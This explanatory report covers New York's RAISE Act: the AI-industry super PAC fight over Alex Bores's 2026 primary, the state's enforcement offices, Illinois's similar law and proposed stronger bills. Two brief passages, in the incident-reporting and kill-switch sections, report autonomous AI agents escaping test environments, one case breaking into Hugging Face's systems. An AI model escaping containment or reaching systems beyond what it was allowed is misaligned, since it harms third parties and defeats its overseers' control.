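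Think Big's first advertisement attacked the RAISE Act, warning that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The warning was fair in December 2025 but did not describe the final law well. Leading the Future itself came to accept the rewritten version, according to the Associated Press article *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The group still kept attacking the man who wrote the original bill.

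The next advertisement attacked Bores over his work at the data company Palantir. It cost $326,000, compared with nearly $120,000 for the first, according to City & State (2026). Bores sent the group a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements, but Think Big continued its campaign. Bores says he left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future, so he was helping to pay for a campaign that used the company's reputation against Bores.

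The shift suggests that Think Big didn't expect the RAISE Act to hurt Bores much with Manhattan Democrats. A safety law that the industry disliked was probably an asset in that primary, while a job at Palantir was a liability. It is harder to tell how Think Big divided its later spending between the RAISE Act and Palantir. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the watchdog group filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in May 2026, alleging that Think Big and a sister group, American Mission, paid for goods and services through shell companies to conceal their spending.

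### The groups that spent for Bores

In February 2026 a second network, Public First, entered the race on Bores's side. The network, led by the former Oklahoma congressman Brad Carson, was set up to counter Leading the Future. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, began with $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

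Anthropic gave the network $20 million. Carson told the Associated Press that the network had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations, and he disputed that it was Anthropic's tool. By his figures, Anthropic supplied about two-fifths of the money, which makes it a major donor, but calling the network "Anthropic's super PAC" is inaccurate. The reporting traces the opposing side's money to Brockman and to investors in OpenAI, not to OpenAI itself, so headlines about a fight between the two companies are slightly oversimplified.

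Super PACs must report large expenditures within a day or two near an election. These reports, each titled FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), give running totals for the race, and Transformer has continued the count since then:

| Count as of | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | $1.22 million | About $450,000 |
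| June 9 | $6.47 million | $3.90 million |
| December 1 | $8.16 million | $15.03 million |

The June figures come from separate FEC reports for each committee, and the final figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Some accounts give $13.1 million for that PAC, which seems to be an election-night count. The higher figure may include double counting, because Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) has six entries for digital advertising of exactly $294,142 each between June 15 and June 17. These could be six purchases, or fewer purchases reported more than once. The PAC reported spending $20.07 million in total by the end of September, so the higher figure is possible.

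Most of the money for Bores came very late. If the December count is correct, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported nearly three-quarters of its spending on him after June 9, two weeks before the vote. It bought television time, newspaper advertisements, digital billboards and a $3,330 billboard on a truck.

Smaller groups also supported Bores. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $1.9 million from the super PAC You Can Push Back and about $580,000 from another, Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 in the last week. These sums bring the total for Bores to almost $18 million, close to the $19 million Rogelberg reports. Leading the Future told Janssen the figure was $21 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million, some or all of which may already be in these totals.

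Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores. By early June, Anthropic employees had contributed $186,000 and OpenAI employees $57,500, despite the role of OpenAI's president in the campaign against him.

### The result

Eight candidates ran, as Campbell and Wuthmann reported in *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat* (2026). The winner needed only the most votes, not a majority.

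| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Three others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Lasher won by 4,303 votes. The groups supporting Bores had spent about $500 for each vote he received.

Bores lost to Lasher, a supporter of his bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press reports how he voted in the Assembly's roll call of June 12, 2025, but as a co-sponsor he almost certainly voted yes. Carson said before the primary that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would "win either way".

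### Why Bores lost

If the attacks persuaded 2,152 people, about 2 percent of everyone who voted, to vote for Lasher instead of Bores, they changed the outcome. An $8 million campaign in a single district could plausibly have done that.

But the attacks also brought Bores money and national attention that an Assembly member in a crowded primary wouldn't normally get. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigned for the RAISE Act, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Calvin's view, the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat.

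The polls support only part of this. Two February polls by Schoen Cooperman Research, three months after Leading the Future had named Bores, put him at 9 and 11 percent and Lasher at 8 and 6 percent. Another poll that month put both men at around 20 percent, so these numbers are rough. By mid-May, an Emerson College poll had Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20, with about a third of voters undecided. Lasher rose at least as far as Bores, though no AI group had spent heavily to elect him. Bores might also have risen without the fight, because voters had started paying attention and the early leader, Schlossberg, was fading.

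The last five weeks provide especially little evidence that the counter-spending worked. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent most of its money in that period, but between the Emerson poll and the vote Bores gained about 15 points and Lasher gained about 17. Bores might still have done worse without the money.

Lasher had strong advantages of his own. He had worked for Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three supported him, as did much of the West Side's political establishment (Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026). Many of the district's influential Democratic clubs also backed him (Nichols, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026). Carolyn Maloney, who represented much of the East Side in Congress for thirty years, endorsed Bores.

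Bloomberg also contributed $10 million to help Lasher, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Counting that contribution, about $18 million went toward electing Lasher or defeating Bores, and about $19 million toward electing Bores. These totals were nearly even, so AI money did not simply overwhelm Bores. Money also didn't guarantee votes in this race. George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking President Trump (not the investor Ron Conway), had raised $6.6 million for his own campaign by early June, more than any other candidate, and finished fifth.

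The map of the vote fits the local explanation best. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, but he also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to carry. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Older Democrats are the most likely to know Nadler and trust his choice of successor. But they also watch more television, so the pattern could mean that Think Big's advertisements worked.

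It is hard to say whom the crowded field hurt, because the results don't show voters' second choices. More than a quarter of voters chose neither of the top two candidates. Bores would have needed about 58 percent of those voters to win a two-person race, which is possible if many of Schlossberg's supporters were young.

The money spent in support of Bores may also have hurt him. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate in early June, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire spent on his behalf. Schlossberg told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Before February, Bores could present himself as one legislator standing up to a very rich industry. That was harder by June, when AI money was paying for far more advertising for him than against him. On election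 night, Lasher told both companies that he wouldn't "be taking my cues from either of you".

The race was probably less about AI than the spending suggests. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, though it had risen in importance faster than any other. The survey was national, and AI must have mattered more in a district full of advertisements about it. But many voters there were choosing between two liberal Assembly members with similar views on AI, and could easily have decided on other grounds.

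The RAISE Act most likely didn't cost Bores the seat. It prompted an $8 million campaign against him, but it also gave him a national reputation and most of his outside money, and set him apart from Lasher. Without the bill, the race quite possibly wouldn't have been close.

### Does this kind of spending deter legislators?

Bores's supporters had said all along that Leading the Future's campaign against him was meant to influence other politicians. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum that put his chance of winning at 41 percent, argued that the group wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician as a warning to the rest. Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire, gave the same reason for his pledge.

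Adam Kovacevich founded the Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that had asked Hochul for a veto. He agreed that both networks were partly sending signals. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First was promising to protect those who did. He thought Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and had failed.

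Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. When asked about it, the group's co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that they would keep backing candidates who favored a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin thought the group held back because it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. It may also have held back because the seat went to another supporter of the RAISE Act.

CNBC counted 25 primary victories among the 28 candidates the group had backed, with one loss and two races still to come. AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, as Kovacevich pointed out, and incumbents usually win, so this record is limited evidence of the group's influence. Bores is the only candidate Think Big has spent money to defeat. It spent more than $10 million supporting 16 other Democrats, including the New York representatives Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, so a legislator watching would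 have seen rewards as well as a threat.

Some legislators weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign for the state senate and won on the same day that Bores lost. In New York, Gounardes introduced a stricter successor to the RAISE Act four months after the primary. Such examples can't show how many others were deterred, because a legislator who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would leave no record.

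Legislators elsewhere also can't count on the help that Bores got. Jobs and Democracy PAC has put about four-fifths of its election spending into his race. A few hundred thousand dollars of attack ads could seriously threaten a state legislator in an ordinary district. Kovacevich found it hard to see another battle like this one coming. If he is right, the next sponsor Leading the Future targets may not have $19 million in support.

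## How is New York preparing to enforce the law, and have other states followed?

The final law creates an unnamed office in the Department of Financial Services, which Governor Hochul named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in her 2026 State of the State message. She announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on September 21, nine months after signing the act, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Gilman was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company. As deputy director, he oversees the rollout of the RAISE Act.

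WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time employees would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it and said hiring was underway.

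Both teams were therefore still recruiting in the last months before the law took effect. A small staff can probably handle the paperwork, since only a handful of companies count as large developers. People who can judge whether a company's risk assessment is sound are harder to find, because AI companies want to hire them too.

### Who does what from January 1, 2027

Frontier developers of every size must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. Large developers must also register with the office and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Members of the public can report incidents too, but under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, DIGIT must review developers' reports and does not have to review the public's.

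An employee who thought her company was hiding an incident could presumably use the public channel. She could also use a portal for technology workers that James's office publicized in September, Spangler reports. But the RAISE Act itself wouldn't protect her from retaliation, whereas California's SB 53 protects some employees.

If a company breaks the law, DIGIT usually has to rely on the attorney general to sue. It must consider sending her the incident reports and risk summaries it receives, but it doesn't have to send them. The attorney general's ASSET Unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, assist the office's other investigators and draft policy proposals.

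DIGIT can itself impose the fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register, after notice and a hearing. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentions fines of $1 million in its headline, but the attorney general has to sue for those. She might be able to seek that much from an unregistered company too, because the law lets her sue a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document", and a registration statement is arguably such a document.

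### Fees and new rules

Large developers pay DIGIT's costs of administering the act in "pro rata shares". The law doesn't specify how to calculate the shares, and it sets no maximum. If the work cost $6 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $750,000 each, which is only 0.15 percent of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. If shares were based on revenue, the biggest companies would pay most of the total. The fees cover only work on the RAISE Act, so the state has to fund anything else DIGIT does from other sources.

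DIGIT's power to demand more information from companies, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), may be more important. DIGIT might, for example, require companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt, which would restore part of the June bill.

A company could object that the Legislature had deliberately left such thefts off its list of incidents. New York's highest court accepted similar objections when it struck down a state health agency's smoking rules in 1987 and New York City's limit on large sugary drinks in 2014, because the agencies had made policy choices that belonged to legislators. DIGIT would have a stronger case than those agencies, since its law expressly mentions additional reporting requirements. But a rule that restored the whole list of near misses would be riskier than one that required more detail about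 incidents already on the list.

DIGIT can also let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of New York's, if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

### What will the public see?

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Safety plan | Anyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report on each new model | Anyone, with redactions |
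| List of registered large developers | Anyone |
| Incident report | DIGIT and any government body it shares the report with |
| Summary of risks from internal use | DIGIT and any government body it shares the summary with |
| DIGIT's yearly report | Anyone, from January 2028, with incidents anonymized and combined |

Incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, so DIGIT can refuse a journalist's request for them. They stay exempt when DIGIT passes them to another agency. The law doesn't require DIGIT to announce particular incidents, but it doesn't expressly forbid this either, so DIGIT could presumably warn the public about a serious one.

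Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report might reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. Companies may also write more candidly if they know their competitors and customers won't read the report. The law requires them to report either way, but the report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement", which a developer that expected publication would have good reason to keep very short.

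The case against secrecy starts with the law's own finding that the public as well as the government needs "timely and accurate information". A yearly report isn't timely, and with the names removed it may not be very informative either, because so few companies build frontier models. If DIGIT received only one report in a year, it probably couldn't describe it usefully without identifying the company.

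American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which publishes many of the reports after removing identifying details. DIGIT could try something similar with AI incidents, perhaps after the company has fixed the problem. Removing those details would hide a company's identity less well in AI, again because there are so few companies, but outside researchers would learn more from a delayed account of one incident than from a yearly total.

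A break-in in July 2026 shows how little companies might disclose under the final law. Autonomous AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI testing environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Had the law applied, OpenAI would have had to report this as a loss of control only if somebody had died or been injured. It might have had to report it under the clause on models that deceive their developers, but that duty would have depended on what the agents did to OpenAI, even though the victim was Hugging Face.

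Ben Snyder of Encode AI told Fox-Sowell that outside researchers investigating the break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information. He said that regulators and the public learn much of what they know about AI risks from voluntary disclosures and from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers for it. Under New York's law, regulators will receive internal risk summaries that companies have had no duty to give them. The public will benefit mainly from the documents that companies must publish about each new model.

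### Illinois

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores said it showed that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety. The best evidence for this since then is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but the requirements for safety plans and audits start in 2028.

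The Illinois terms in the table come from LegiScan's summary and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate sent to the House. The maximum fine comes from Dougherty's (2026) *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

| Provision | California's SB 53 | New York's final law | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
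| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| What a safety plan must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Specific protection for AI safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
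| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Illinois's drafters clearly used New York's text as well as California's. Their rule against developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement copies New York's almost word for word. The shorter deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations also match New York's law rather than California's SB 53, so the main concessions that Bores and Gounardes won from Hochul spread to another state within months. The law firm Kilpatrick had predicted in *From Transparency to Oversight* that companies might design their procedures around New York's 72-hour deadline, and they have even more reason to now that Illinois uses the same one.

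The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modeled on the laws of California and New York. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market and said this would effectively create a national standard. According to Dougherty, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could lead in "advancing aligned frameworks". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

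Illinois went further than New York mainly by requiring audits. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, and which has none in the developer. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on safety plans and transparency. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is close to the audit requirement that New York's sponsors dropped in June 2025. (Dougherty writes that New York requires one audit when a company first qualifies as large, but the final law requires none.)

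Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and a ban on local AI regulation as distinctive features of the Illinois law.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Consumer Technology Association had raised a similar worry in New York. Auditors have some time to prepare before 2028, but they still lack those standards.

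Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a model may still be too dangerous to release even if an auditor confirms that the company did everything in its safety plan.

Bores's claim has held up so far. Illinois passed a stronger law with the support of two leading AI companies, seven months after City & State warned in December 2025 that a shared standard would make stronger rules harder to pass. But all three states use California's definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue test, and none sets a legal limit on how much risk a company may take. Companies still decide what to promise, though states have added better ways to check those promises.

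Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety plans.

### A kill switch and a second RAISE Act

Hochul has become more willing to regulate since she cut back the June bill. At the September news conference where she introduced Gilman, she said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way of shutting a system down. WRFA reported that over the coming months she would explore ways to build on the RAISE Act.

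Her announcement followed several cases of AI agents breaking out of supposedly sealed test environments. Executives of several major AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown that same month.

Hochul didn't present a bill or explain how a kill switch would work. A federal bill from July 2026 gives one definition, requiring developers to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Governor Newsom has also proposed a kill switch, two years after he vetoed SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement. Critics of SB 1047 objected that developers can't shut down copies of open models that other people run, and that objection also applies to a kill switch.

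DIGIT might use its current powers to ask companies whether they have such a mechanism, but making them build one would almost certainly require a new law.

The RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731), which Gounardes and Jordan Wright introduced in October, goes much further. It would apply to developers of frontier models that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue. Hochul's amendments exempted rich companies that haven't released a product, and this bill would cover them. It would still leave out a startup that had spent $150 million on a model.

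The bill would require companies to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and to give notice within 72 hours if either that automation or risk increases significantly. Developers would also need risk assessments every 90 days. Snyder wants the bill's state-licensed examiners to have the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies can't run "circles around them".

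The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing a company uses for training or automated research when this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. The June bill also allowed court orders, but it included no similar power to limit computing.

The fines would also be far higher. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* puts the maximum at $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation that lasted a year could cost about $1.1 billion, enough to matter even to the largest AI companies.

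The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on November 2. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, and bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the sponsors will most likely have to reintroduce it in January. It is unclear whether Hochul would sign it. She has said she wants to build on the RAISE Act, but later in November she vetoed a much milder bill on AI accuracy warnings because she considered the bill inflexible.

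### Legal challenges

The Trump administration opposes state laws like New York's and has a task force to challenge them in court. After Hochul's September announcement, a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Neither the official nor the press coverage of the new portal and the ASSET Unit mentioned a lawsuit.

A legal challenge may be more likely once the law imposes duties on companies. The act directs that if a court strikes down one part, such as the duty to publish safety plans, the rest should survive. Incident reports could then continue, but the public would lose its best source of information about what companies had promised.

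The final law has no enforcement record yet, because nobody has to comply with it before January 1, 2027. Outsiders may wait some time after that for evidence, since the first summaries of internal risks will be confidential and DIGIT doesn't have to publish anything about incidents until 2028. A lawsuit by the attorney general would probably be the first public sign of how strictly New York intends to enforce the law.
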